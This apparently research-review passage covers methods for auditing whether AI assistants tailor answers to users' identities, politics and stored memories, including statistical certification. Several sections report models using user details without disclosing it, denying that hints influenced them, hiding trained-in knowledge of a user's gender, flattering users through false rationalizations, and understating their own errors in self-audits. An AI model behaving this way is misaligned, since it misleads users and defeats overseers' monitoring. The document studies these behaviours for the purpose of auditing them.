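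The rule for verbalization counts a dismissal as a citation, so a model that calls a detail irrelevant has verbalized it even if the detail then changes the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often dismissed details this way, describing one demographic detail as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Of 30 biases found in the other six models, the search excluded 10 for Grok because its reasoning mentioned the attribute. These exclusions don't mean that Grok is unbiased. If the tenant's model wrote that the profile was irrelevant and still slanted its answer, the tenant would be worse off than if the model had said nothing.

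Training a model to reason at length did not make it more open about its biases either. In loan decisions, QwQ-32B had the same number of unmentioned biases as a closely related model without that training.

### When the model recognizes the user

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues provide evidence about users themselves in *user awareness in frontier models* (August 2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, places a logged-in user's email address in the model's context. The researchers supplied 280 identities this way, each with a memory file giving the person's name and profession. The identities were 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 invented members of the general public.

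Claude then did tasks unrelated to the user's identity. In one, it chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and stated how confident it was that it would act that way. Its confidence was 1.4 points lower on average for the well-known AI people than for the general public. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, it was 5.0 points lower. The averages for members of the public varied with a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points, which serves as a noise floor. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests from Askell as suspicious. The researchers stress that these results concern the model's response to a name and are not evidence about the person.

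An AI judge found that Claude's reasoning mentioned a recognizable user in 118 of 14,066 runs, or 0.84%. This may overstate how often Claude disclosed using personal details, because it could mention the user without saying that this affected its answer. The count may also miss some mentions, because the researchers had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may omit passing remarks.

The full reasoning might not have revealed the cause anyway, because most of the effect evidently doesn't depend on the written reasoning. With reasoning switched off, confidence dropped by 1.1 to 1.3 points for well-known AI people, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 points with it on. For Askell, the drop stayed at about 5 points.

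The results were different when the attribute was stated outright. When the memory file said that an invented user tested Claude for misaligned behaviour, Claude discussed the user in its reasoning in up to 25% of responses, depending on the user's identity. Switching reasoning off also weakened the effect much more than when Claude had to infer the attribute. Experiments that state the attribute may therefore overestimate how often models disclose what they infer.

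The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower for Askell in 22 of them, significantly so in 16, and significantly higher in none. Among older models, GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in its reasoning in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The newest GPT and Claude models in the study did so in less than 3%, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 63%. The effects on behaviour did not decline similarly, so an auditor who tracked only mentions would have wrongly concluded that the problem was disappearing.

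Celebrities from outside AI had almost no effect on Claude's confidence, and the people who affected GLM-5.2 most strongly were not the ones who affected Claude. A test with a few invented names could miss this kind of tailoring. But most of the tasks were self-assessments or grading, so the study doesn't show how much recognition affects advice.

### Whether reasoning discloses a user's opinion

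A test of users' opinions is closer to the tenant's case. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), Gema, Rajani and colleagues gave 15 open-weight models 5,000 prompts that revealed a user's preference or trait, such as political leaning or level of expertise. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool. It was either a plain summary or raw text, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reuses the test and gives an example in which a model judges whether clean-energy tax credits are sound policy while another message reveals the user's politics.

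Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than mention. They asked whether the reasoning stated an intention to tailor the answer to the preference. Let $f$ be the share of answers that take the user's side, and $s$ the share of those whose reasoning states this intention. The share that take the user's side without saying so is

$$u = f(1 - s).$$

In all 15 models, $s$ was lower when the preference came from a tool than when it was in the message, and lower when the model had to infer it than when a summary stated it. The undisclosed share $u$ was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for preferences returned by tools. An assistant that searches past chats or connected apps gets personal details in a similar way, so its reasoning may be especially uninformative about whether it used them.

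Some of these undisclosed cases may be coincidences. Each scenario appears with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cues and always chose the same side would match the user half the time. Pooled across models, the actual match rates were 43% to 58%. The researchers kept only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the cue, but sampling variation could still lead it to take one on the next run.

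Answers that match the user's preference by chance could also produce a difference in measured disclosure between message and tool cues. Suppose a model always discloses when a preference sways its answer. If message cues sway 20% of answers and the other 80% split evenly, 60% match the user's preference and the measured disclosure rate is $s = 20/60 = 33\%$. If tool cues sway only 4% and the rest split evenly, 52% match and $s = 4/52 = 8\%$. Disclosure appears to fall sharply even though the model disclosed every influence in both cases. Comparing answers given under opposite cues in the same scenario would show how many the cue changed.

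Access to a model's reasoning, in addition to its answer, also did little to help other models detect tailoring. GPT-5.6-Luna scored transcripts from eight of the models for signs of tailoring. With the reasoning included, it ranked an answer that followed the user's preference above a comparison answer 71% to 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. Including the reasoning raised this rate by 1 to 2 percentage points when the preference was in the message, and by no detectable amount when the preference came from a tool. For GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, the increase was 2 to 3 points in every condition.

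Instructions to be more open had mixed effects. Telling models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed the difference between tool and message cues in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because undisclosed use of preferences in the message became more common. Telling models that a monitor would review their reasoning didn't reliably help either.

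A model's reasoning can also lead it to agree with the user while reading like an independent argument. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) identified 1,462 sentences in a small DeepSeek-R1 model's reasoning that strongly influenced sycophantic errors. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 41% of them as false rationalization (plausible but incorrect argument) and 22% as deference to the user's suggestion. A monitor that looked only for references to the user's opinion would miss much of the false rationalization.

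### Asking the model directly

Questioning a model after it answers could reveal influences that its reasoning left out. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. One hint said that a user who was usually correct believed the answer was B. With this hint, models chose the hinted answer 45.5% of the time, and a keyword search found that 43.6% of all responses acknowledged the hint. When the hint was instead a note claiming that the system had confirmed the answer, models chose the wrong answer only 8.2% of the time, so ordinary mistakes probably explain little of the 45.5%.

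Mehta's main experiment used the user-belief hint and a fake verification tag. The models acknowledged these hints in 20.7% of their initial responses. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them, they reported noticing hints 99.4% of the time. Mehta describes the gap as deliberate omission, but says that models may report hints because the question mentions them.

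Admitting to having seen a hint is also different from admitting that it changed the answer. In 382 cases, models chose the hinted answer without first mentioning the hint. The paper classifies their follow-up responses as denials in 317 of these cases and admissions in 65. Given the 99.4% figure, the most likely explanation is that in most of these cases the models admitted noticing the hint but denied that it influenced them. A tenant who asks "Did you see my profile, and did it affect you?" should therefore treat the two answers separately.

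Asking models in advance to disclose hints caused other problems. When Mehta told models to check for hints before answering, they reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. This figure may be inflated, because the keyword search counts any response containing the word "hint", including "I see no hints". In another experiment, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and made models more likely to choose the hinted answers. Because the instruction changes how models answer, an auditor who adds it is no longer observing the assistant's normal behaviour.

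Models' answers to direct questions can be sycophantic. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) links the left-leaning results of standard political questionnaires to models adapting to the person they infer is asking. For the same reason, a model could reassure a tenant who asks whether politics affected its answer.

Asking what the model has inferred about the user is no more reliable. Tonneau and colleagues had three models classify users as Black, white or unknown. They recognized Black users from explicit statements in 65% to 99% of cases, but from earlier conversation in less than 2%. An "unknown" classification doesn't rule out an effect on the model's advice, since the same words can change an answer without the model naming a group.

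### Invented profiles and self-audits

Models also make claims about users that nothing in the conversation supports. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users. The models then did six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the user's home. An independent AI judge checked 143,616 claims about the users against the three facts. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims relied on a stereotype or had no basis. For example, a model might assume that a software engineer lives in a modern, functional flat.

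The rate ranged from 27% for gifts to 58% for descriptions of the home. Some of this is due to the tasks, because nobody could describe a stranger's home without inventing details. The study doesn't test whether an invented detail affects the model's later answers.

When the researchers instead asked the models to list everything they could infer about the user, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. A user who asks an assistant what it has inferred may therefore get a cautious list that leaves out assumptions the assistant makes when writing for that user.

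Each model also audited its own responses, using the same categories as the judge.

| Model | Unsupported claims, by its own audit | Unsupported claims, by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | 35.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Models that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them (rank correlation −0.60 across all 12 models). The 95% confidence interval is wide, from −0.90 to +0.06, because there were so few models. The true correlation could be close to zero, but a strong positive one is unlikely, so a low number of reported problems isn't a good reason for a buyer to choose an assistant.

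Self-audits were more useful for comparing responses from the same model. They ranked a response with an above-median rate of unsupported claims above one with a below-median rate 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. An auditor could use them to decide which responses to check first. The judge is a better basis for the final count, since it and a human annotator agreed on whether the evidence supported a claim for 95% of 400 claims.

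### Models trained to deny what they know

These methods are easier to judge when researchers have planted the hidden knowledge themselves. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one version of Gemma 2 9B to treat every user as a woman and another to treat every user as a man. The training data contained 500 questions on subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that suited one gender. Other examples trained the model to deny knowing the user's gender, and a much larger set of unrelated chats made the training harder to detect in the activations.

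The researchers tested the models on two-choice questions whose correct answer depended on the user's gender. The models did about as well as the original model did when told the gender. Yet when asked directly, the version trained on female users answered that it had no information about the user's gender, so a check that relied on this answer would have missed that it was using this information.

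A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, acted as the auditor and guessed whether the user was male or female, a task where random guessing would be right half the time. Asking directly worked poorly because a plain denial gave the auditor no information. The best text-only techniques got around the trained denial and raised the auditor's success rate to more than 90%.

The researchers also gave the auditor words or concepts extracted from the model's activations, using tools related to the plain-language decoders described earlier. The auditor did better with these than with the reply alone, but worse than with the best text-only techniques. Words or concepts extracted from the original model didn't help, which suggests that the useful signal came from the hidden knowledge. The signal was sometimes ambiguous because it included words for both genders.

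Internal methods did less well partly because a model can deny knowing a detail without using it, so the activations during a denial may contain little trace of the user's gender. An auditor should also read the activations while the model gives advice that depends on gender, because it then has to use what it learned.

The auditor already knew that the model had learned the user's gender, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to an ordinary audit. It had to choose between two genders and would have named one even for a model that was hiding nothing, so the result gives no false-alarm rate. Suppose a method detects 90% of models with a hidden user attribute and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 5% of models have such an attribute, only $0.045/(0.045 + 0.095) \approx 32\%$ of the flagged models do. An auditor who didn't know which attribute to look for would have many more chances of a false alarm.

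Knowledge stored in the weights can also make a swap test inaccurate, because it affects the answers given without a profile. Suppose that, without a profile, the original model gives advice suited to women in 50% of its answers and the fine-tuned model does so in 95%. Adding "the user is a woman" to the fine-tuned model's prompt might leave the rate at 95%. Then $r(a) - r(\varnothing) = 0$, and the auditor finds no effect of gender.

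Adding "the user is a man" might lower the rate to 10%, which would show that the model treats an unidentified user as a woman. But a model can have such a default without having learned anything about a particular user. To find out whether fine-tuning caused this default, the auditor would have to ask the same questions of the model before fine-tuning.

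## Audits of assistants in public use

Most of the experiments described so far ran a model directly or called it through its programming interface (API), where the researcher writes the whole input. The tenant instead uses a product built around a model. A product such as ChatGPT adds hidden instructions, stored memories, filters and tools, and the provider can change any of them without notice. To find out what users get, an auditor has to test the product itself, usually through ordinary accounts and with much less control than in those experiments.

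### The same prompt in the API and the product

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, once through the API and once through the web product. They switched off memory and other personalization, opened a new chat for every prompt and sent both copies within seconds of each other. Across nine benchmarks, the web products scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average than the APIs.

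Some of the largest gaps between the API and the product were in sycophancy. The test used 100 pairs of personal disputes, each a real post and a rewrite that reversed who was in the wrong. A model that sides with the writer both times is agreeing regardless of the facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 27.4% of pairs through the API and 55.8% in the product. For Gemini 3 Flash in its fast mode, the figures were 14.2% and 33.2%. GPT 5.3 Instant showed no significant difference. The models had no personal details, so these results don't show tailoring, but an audit run through the API could badly understate how readily a product agrees with its users.

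The noise floor is also higher in the products than through the API. Repeating a question changed whether the answer was correct 3.1% of the time through the API and 5.2% of the time in the products. For GPT 5.4 Thinking on one commonsense test, the figures were 4.1% and 22.5%. An auditor who measured the noise floor through the API and then compared two users' answers in the product could easily mistake ordinary variation for tailoring.

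The cause of these gaps is unclear. The researchers could not confirm that the API and the product ran the same version of each model. When they added publicly circulated copies of the product's hidden instructions to the API prompts, the answers became about as variable as the product's. The average absolute gap in scores hardly changed, falling from 6.5 points to 6.4. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that hidden instructions may also tell the model to adapt to the user's tone, which an API test would miss.

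For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the model named Tesla in 93% of its answers through the API but in only 35% of those from users' accounts. The paper attributes such differences to personalization. But the comparison changed both the product and the account, and a later study found that products give different answers even with personalization off. Having the same users repeat the prompts with memory off, as the Princeton election audit did, would help separate the two effects.

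### OpenAI's replay of real chats

A provider can avoid some of these problems because it has the chats. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest early audit of this kind. OpenAI released the study in 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR the next year. "First-person" refers to fairness to the person using the chatbot, whereas most earlier work concerned people whom a model was assessing, such as job applicants.

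The researchers took the first message of a real chat, stored a different name for the user and generated new answers. They chose names because ChatGPT often had them. At the time, it had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, and the name was the most common single memory. The names suggested two genders and four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white).

One public prompt was a request for "5 simple projects for ece", an abbreviation that could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time when the user's name was Anthony, but split about evenly between engineering and education when it was Ashley.

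To keep the chats private, the researchers removed identifying information and had GPT-4o compare the answers. People saw only prompts from public datasets. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype. The researchers did not tell it which answer had gone with which name. In an early version they had, and GPT-4o called almost any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they swapped the labels. This is direct evidence that telling an AI judge who received each answer can bias it toward finding tailoring.

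Even identical treatment will sometimes produce a stereotyped pair by chance, so the score subtracts the pairs that run the other way. Suppose a share $p_A$ of one group's answers concern education, a share $p_B$ of the other group's do, and the judge flags every mixed pair. The score is then

$$p_A(1-p_B) - (1-p_A)\,p_B = p_A - p_B.$$

If Ashley's share is 50% and Anthony's is 5%, then 47.5% of random pairs fit the stereotype and 2.5% reverse it. The score is the difference, 45%. If both shares were 50%, the score would be zero, so subtracting the reversed pairs removes the baseline produced by random variation. However, the score counts only differences that fit a harmful stereotype, so a model that gave women shorter answers on every subject might score zero.

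The study covered six OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. It sorted about a third of real prompts into 66 tasks in nine domains, such as employment, health and travel. For GPT-4o mini, the average gender score was below 1% in every domain. Open-ended writing produced the most stereotyping. "Write a story" had the highest rate of any task, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate of any model. The chart showing these rates has a scale marked from 0 to 2% and also covers rap songs, business plans, career advice, medical symptoms, mathematics problems and legal documents.

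The average can be low even if the model tailors its answers strongly on a few prompts. If one prompt in 500 scored 45%, like the example above, and the rest scored zero, the average would be 0.09%.

The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality between groups, but they found small differences in style across 100,000 prompts. GPT-4o rated the answers for female names as more layman-friendly in 53% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Its ratings of simple language correlated only weakly with people's, so this result is less reliable than the stereotype scores.

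For the stereotype scores, the human checks supported the gender results much better than the racial ones.

| Groups compared | Correlation between GPT-4o and human ratings | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white users | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white users | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white users | 0.34 | 42% |

For Hispanic and white users, Llama 3.1 405B reached a correlation of 0.69, twice GPT-4o's. The paper's conclusion that other companies' models would not have been substantially better raters is true for gender but not for this comparison.

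All six models are now old. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) review later first-person studies and find them hard to compare because they use different cues, outcomes and checks. They also tested three models with Chilean names and found differences in vocabulary, tone and content, most consistently in answers about employment. The tests of Amanda Askell's name described earlier show that a name can still affect recent models, but they measured the models' confidence and suspicion, not stereotyping.

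### What a name can stand for

A name is a realistic cue because assistants do store names, and an auditor can change it without changing the request. But a name rarely signals only one attribute. Abeliuk and colleagues give the example of María Quispe, a name that suggests both ethnicity and social class in Chile. If an assistant recommends lower-paid work to María Quispe than to a user with a different surname, the auditor can't attribute the difference to ethnicity or class alone. Changing only the first name, from Javier to Javiera, comes closer to isolating gender.

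Abeliuk's group argues against trying to separate a name's associations completely, because real names carry them together. An auditor who needs to know about class specifically can add tests in which users state their occupation or write in a different style. But a stated occupation such as "VP of Strategy at a consulting firm" both signals status and gives the model a legitimate reason to discuss consulting.

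As Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, people in different groups write differently and ask about different things, and replaying one person's message under another name can't detect the effects of either. The earlier comparison of names, dialect and other cues suggests that this omission matters. A name also reveals little about whether a tenant supports rent control, so a name audit that finds no differences is almost no evidence about whether a model tailors its answers to users' politics.

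### Matched accounts run by AI agents

An auditor without access to a provider's data can create accounts that behave alike but differ in one attribute. It is hard to make the accounts behave realistically without letting the attribute change their behaviour. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o for this in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They tested only the social network X, so their results are about a feed of posts, not a chatbot's answers.

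The researchers wrote 14 personas from census data and a survey of American political types, and gave each persona 80 accounts. Twenty accounts kept the persona's original details. Three other groups of 20 each changed one detail the platform could see: the birth date, a display name suggesting a different gender, or the location of the internet connection. GPT-4o followed the same persona instructions in all 80 accounts, choosing whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The 1,120 accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024 and viewed posts more than 200,000 times.

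For each account, the researchers compared the algorithmic feed with the chronological one, then tested whether the difference depended on age, gender or location. Averaged over all personas, an older age increased the algorithmic feed's excess of toxic content by 0.80 percentage points, and a more urban location reduced its excess of polarizing content by 1.60 points. Neither effect was significant after correction for the 18 tests, and gender had no significant effect on any measure.

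Effects in opposite directions seem to cancel out in the averages. Of 252 estimates for particular personas, 26 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 13 expected by chance. For each of the six kinds of content, joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. Twenty accounts per group are too few to identify reliably which personas were affected, and the researchers call this part of the study exploratory.

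The same design could work for chatbots, but the accounts' conversations could diverge. The agents on X followed fixed instructions, but what they clicked depended on what X showed them. Once two accounts saw different posts, their histories could diverge, which contributed to the final difference between them. In a chatbot audit, an agent playing the tenant would likewise reply to whatever the assistant said. An auditor should send every account the same script to measure only the direct effect of "supports rent control", but let the conversations diverge to measure what happens to users over months.

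Audits of TikTok suggest two further precautions. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts on partisan channels, then checked their recommendations to confirm that the platform had detected the intended politics. It dropped accounts that still failed this check after retraining, so its results describe users whose politics the platform had detected. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used fixed residential internet addresses to keep each account's apparent location constant.

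### What assistants store about users

For an assistant, the equivalent check is whether it stored the attribute at all. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users. The users donated copies of their data, which they had obtained through their right of access under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law.

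ChatGPT created 96% of the memories without being asked, although the researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", and may have missed some that users phrased differently. GPT-4o classified 28% of the memories as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 52% as containing psychological information such as desires, fears or beliefs. The 28% is approximate because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74% of the time.

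The paper describes 84% of the memories as grounded in what users said. That figure is based on how many of a memory's words appear in the user's messages or earlier memories, which is a lenient test. For example, one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana, which matches the user's words but is a guess about their preference. In a stricter check, GPT-4o classified 77% of memories as stating or paraphrasing what the user had said, 14% as following logically from it, and 9% as having weak support or none.

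In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested what users can see and delete. In June and July 2026, they told five assistants 83 personal details about each of two invented users, without asking the assistants to remember them. They then deleted the chats, looked at the memory page and asked about each detail. Finally, they deleted the memories too, waited 48 hours and asked again.

| Assistant | Details stored | Details visible to the user | Answers revealing a detail before memories were deleted | Answers revealing a detail afterwards |
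|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |

Replika, a companion app, still revealed a detail in 13.4% of answers after deletion. The invented details were unusual, to rule out lucky guesses, but that precaution works less well for attributes with few possible values, such as relationship status. Results varied between runs. When the details came from pasted text containing phrases such as "remember this", Copilot revealed them in only 1.9% of answers after deletion. The audit used two invented users, which is too few to tell which figure is typical.

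If an auditor running a swap test deletes a user's memories and treats the account as having no profile, the assistant may still have part of the profile, which would hide some of the tailoring. A new account is a safer baseline. A memory page that doesn't mention the tenant's politics is also weak evidence that the assistant lacks that information.

A stored memory, like a probe result, shows only that a detail was available, not that it changed an answer. Researchers also can't repeat the data-donation method with every assistant. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found memories in ChatGPT's data exports, but no memory field in Gemini's and nothing similar for Claude.

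### What an outsider cannot see or hold fixed

| Part of the product | What an outsider can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Add published copies to API prompts | Whether the copies are complete and current |
| Memory retrieval | Switch memory off or open new accounts | Which details reached the model for a given answer |
| Model version | Submit every condition at the same time | Whether all accounts got the same version, and how long it will stay in use |
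| Account history | Give new accounts identical chats | How accounts with years of history behave |
| Location | Use fixed residential internet addresses | Whether the product infers location in another way |

According to ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), Gemini can now use account history beyond past chats by connecting to Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. Features also change over time. Jarin and colleagues had planned to include Meta AI and Perplexity, but both dropped long-term memory during the study.

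Hidden components don't necessarily invalidate a comparison. If the same hidden instructions apply to the tenant's account and the landlord's, they can't explain a difference between the two. The comparison can mislead when something else changes along with the attribute. For example, if an auditor tests all the tenants on Monday and all the landlords on Tuesday, and the provider updates the model overnight, the effect of the update would look like tailoring. The auditor can remove this problem on average by assigning attributes to accounts at random and submitting the questions together, even without learning what the provider changed. The auditor still won't know which component caused a real difference, or whether the difference will still exist next month.

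### Providers, regulators and outside researchers

A provider can audit its assistant more thoroughly than outsiders can, because it can replay real chats in the system that users have, keep the model version fixed, record which memories reached the model and estimate how often tailoring occurs in ordinary use. But its findings are harder to trust. OpenAI chose the models, the measures and the AI rater for the study of its own products, and nobody outside the company can reproduce the results on private chats. Outsiders can repeat the method on the public prompts, and OpenAI's paper explains how to imitate ChatGPT's stored user instructions through the API.

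A regulator with access to logs and a test system could rerun such a study with its own questions and rater, and check whether a provider's published figures hold for groups the provider left out. But it would need complete records and a test system that matches the deployed one. Morosini and colleagues note that X published its recommendation system's code, but that outsiders can't verify it without the model's weights and production data. They suggest that regulators could run standard sets of agent accounts to check what the company hands over.

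Outside researchers can show that tailoring occurs in the product and estimate its size for the users and questions they tested. They usually can't tell how common it is across all users or which component produced it. Bot detection can also prevent reliable testing, which led Jarin's group to exclude Grok, and providers' terms of service may forbid automated accounts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo ask companies to give researchers anonymized user profiles, or synthetic profiles with the same distribution as real ones, which would make estimates of how often tailoring occurs more realistic.

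### Legal rights over stored details

The legal rights that these audits rely on cover stored data, not answers. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people obtain a copy of the personal data a company processes about them. The GDPR and California's consumer privacy law, the CCPA, also give people rights to have data deleted. A tenant in the EU could use the right to a copy to learn that ChatGPT had stored "supports rent control". Neither the right to a copy nor the right to deletion requires the provider to prove that this detail did not affect an answer.

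Jarin and colleagues go further, recommending that regulators apply the existing rights to assistants' memories and require providers to disclose all user information that can influence an assistant's future behaviour. They also want deletion to mean that the information no longer affects later outputs. A provider could meet the disclosure rule by listing everything that might have shaped the tenant's answer, without testing whether any of it did. The deletion rule is more demanding, because checking it would require evidence about the answers themselves.

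## What can be certified

Suppose an auditor runs a swap test on the tenant's assistant. With "supports rent control" in the profile, 52 of 100 answers favour rent control. With "opposes rent control", 50 of 100 do. The difference is far from significant (p = 0.78), but the data are also compatible with a true difference of more than 10 percentage points. The result therefore doesn't prove that the assistant ignores its users' politics, although the provider would like to publish it as proof. A certificate has to rule out differences that large, which requires another kind of test.

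### Equivalence tests

In an ordinary test, the auditor assumes that there is no difference and looks for evidence against that assumption. Small samples therefore favour the provider, since almost any assistant would pass with ten answers per condition. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor fixes a tolerable difference $\delta$ before collecting data, assumes that the true difference is at least $\delta$, and certifies the assistant only if the data rule this out. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to failure rates, certifying a model only if the data reject the hypothesis that its failure rate is at or above a tolerance.

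A profile could shift answers in either direction, so the auditor has to rule out both $+\delta$ and $-\delta$, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. The table shows how the verdict changes with sample size when 52% of one group's answers and 50% of the other's are favourable, and the tolerance $\delta$ is 5 points.

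| Answers per condition | 90% interval for the difference, in points | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9.6 to 13.6 | Not significant | Not certified |
| 2,000 | −0.6 to 4.6 | Not significant | Certified |
| 20,000 | 1.2 to 2.8 | Significant | Certified |

In the last row the profile clearly has an effect, but the effect is smaller than the tolerance.

If the true difference is zero and about half of all answers are favourable, the number of answers needed per condition for an 80% chance of passing is approximately

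$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.28)^2 \times 2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2}.$$

A tolerance of 5 points takes about 1,710 answers per condition, and a tolerance of 1 point takes about 43,000.

Choosing the tolerance $\delta$ is a value judgement, since even a small shift adds up over many users. The auditor has to choose it before seeing the interval, because otherwise they could pick a tolerance just wide enough to contain it. As with any swap test, the result applies only to the kind of prompts sampled, and effects in opposite directions can still cancel out when averaged over questions.

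### How much a clean sample proves

An auditor may instead want to limit how often tailoring occurs. Suppose each test examines one randomly chosen question and gives a verdict of "tailored" or "not tailored". If the true rate of tailoring is $p$, the probability that $n$ independent tests all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

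If none of n tests finds a tailored answer, the 95% upper limit on the rate of tailored answers is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is therefore about 0.3% after a thousand such tests, and certifying a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 of them. One tailored answer among the thousand would raise the limit to 0.47%.

This limit is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided form, which gives a limit of $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$ after a clean sample at 95% confidence, or about $3.7/n$. The paper applies it to repeated answers to one fixed prompt, whereas earlier work on rare failures drew prompts from datasets. The arithmetic is the same, but a thousand clean answers to the rent-control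 question limit the failure rate on that question only, while one clean answer to each of a thousand random questions limits the average rate across questions.

Nazeri and colleagues also compute lower bounds that are certain if their classifier of harmful text is correct. They search the tree of possible answers to a prompt, steering towards harmful ones, and add up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers they find. An auditor with the model's weights could use this method to prove, for example, that a model brings up an irrelevant personal detail with a probability of at least one in a million. The auditor couldn't use it to prove that the model does so rarely, because the method gives only a lower bound.

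In the limit of $3/n$, $n$ is the number of tests, and a single test may need many answers. One answer is enough if the auditor only checks whether an assistant mentions a user's illness in reply to a geography question. But to detect a shift in emphasis, the auditor must compare many answers to the same question. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% took about 1,560 answers per condition at the usual 5% significance level. At that level, a model that never tailored its answers would fail about 50 tests in a thousand, so the auditor needs a much stricter level. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per test, such a model has a 99% chance of passing all thousand tests, but each test then takes about 5,500 answers per condition, or about 11 million answers in all.

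The calculation assumes 80% power, so those tests would also miss a fifth of the 5-point shifts, which raises the upper limit from 0.3% to $0.3\%/0.8 \approx 0.37\%$. After a clean result, the auditor could state with 95% confidence that swapping "supports rent control" for "opposes rent control" shifts the share of favourable answers by 5 points or more on at most 0.37% of questions like those sampled. The statement would not cover the user's age or occupation, smaller shifts, or omissions that the measure of favourability doesn't detect.

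### Certifying with an imperfect judge

People can't read 11 million answers, so an AI judge has to decide whether each one was tailored. The judge is fallible and flags a share $s$ of tailored answers and a share $f$ of the others. Feng and colleagues use the earlier formula for such a judge to convert a tolerance $\alpha$ for the true rate of tailoring into a tolerance for the flagged rate, $\alpha' = f + (s - f)\,\alpha$. With $s = 0.85$ and $f = 0.15$, a true rate of 5% corresponds to a flagged rate of 18.5%. An auditor who compared the flagged rate directly with 5% would reject a model that never tailors, because the judge would flag 15% of its answers. If the judge instead missed half of all tailored answers and raised no false alarms, the auditor would accept a model that tailored 9% of its answers, because only 4.5% would be flagged.

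The auditor has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from a smaller set of answers that people have labelled, and Feng and colleagues lower the passing threshold to allow for the uncertainty. This uncertainty limits how small a tolerance can be certified. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 untailored answers and the judge wrongly flagged 15% of them. The standard error of that 15% is 1.1 percentage points, and judging more unlabelled answers won't reduce it. Even with unlimited judged answers, a model that never tailored would have only about an even chance of passing at a tolerance of 2.6%, and a tolerance of 0.1% would be out of reach.

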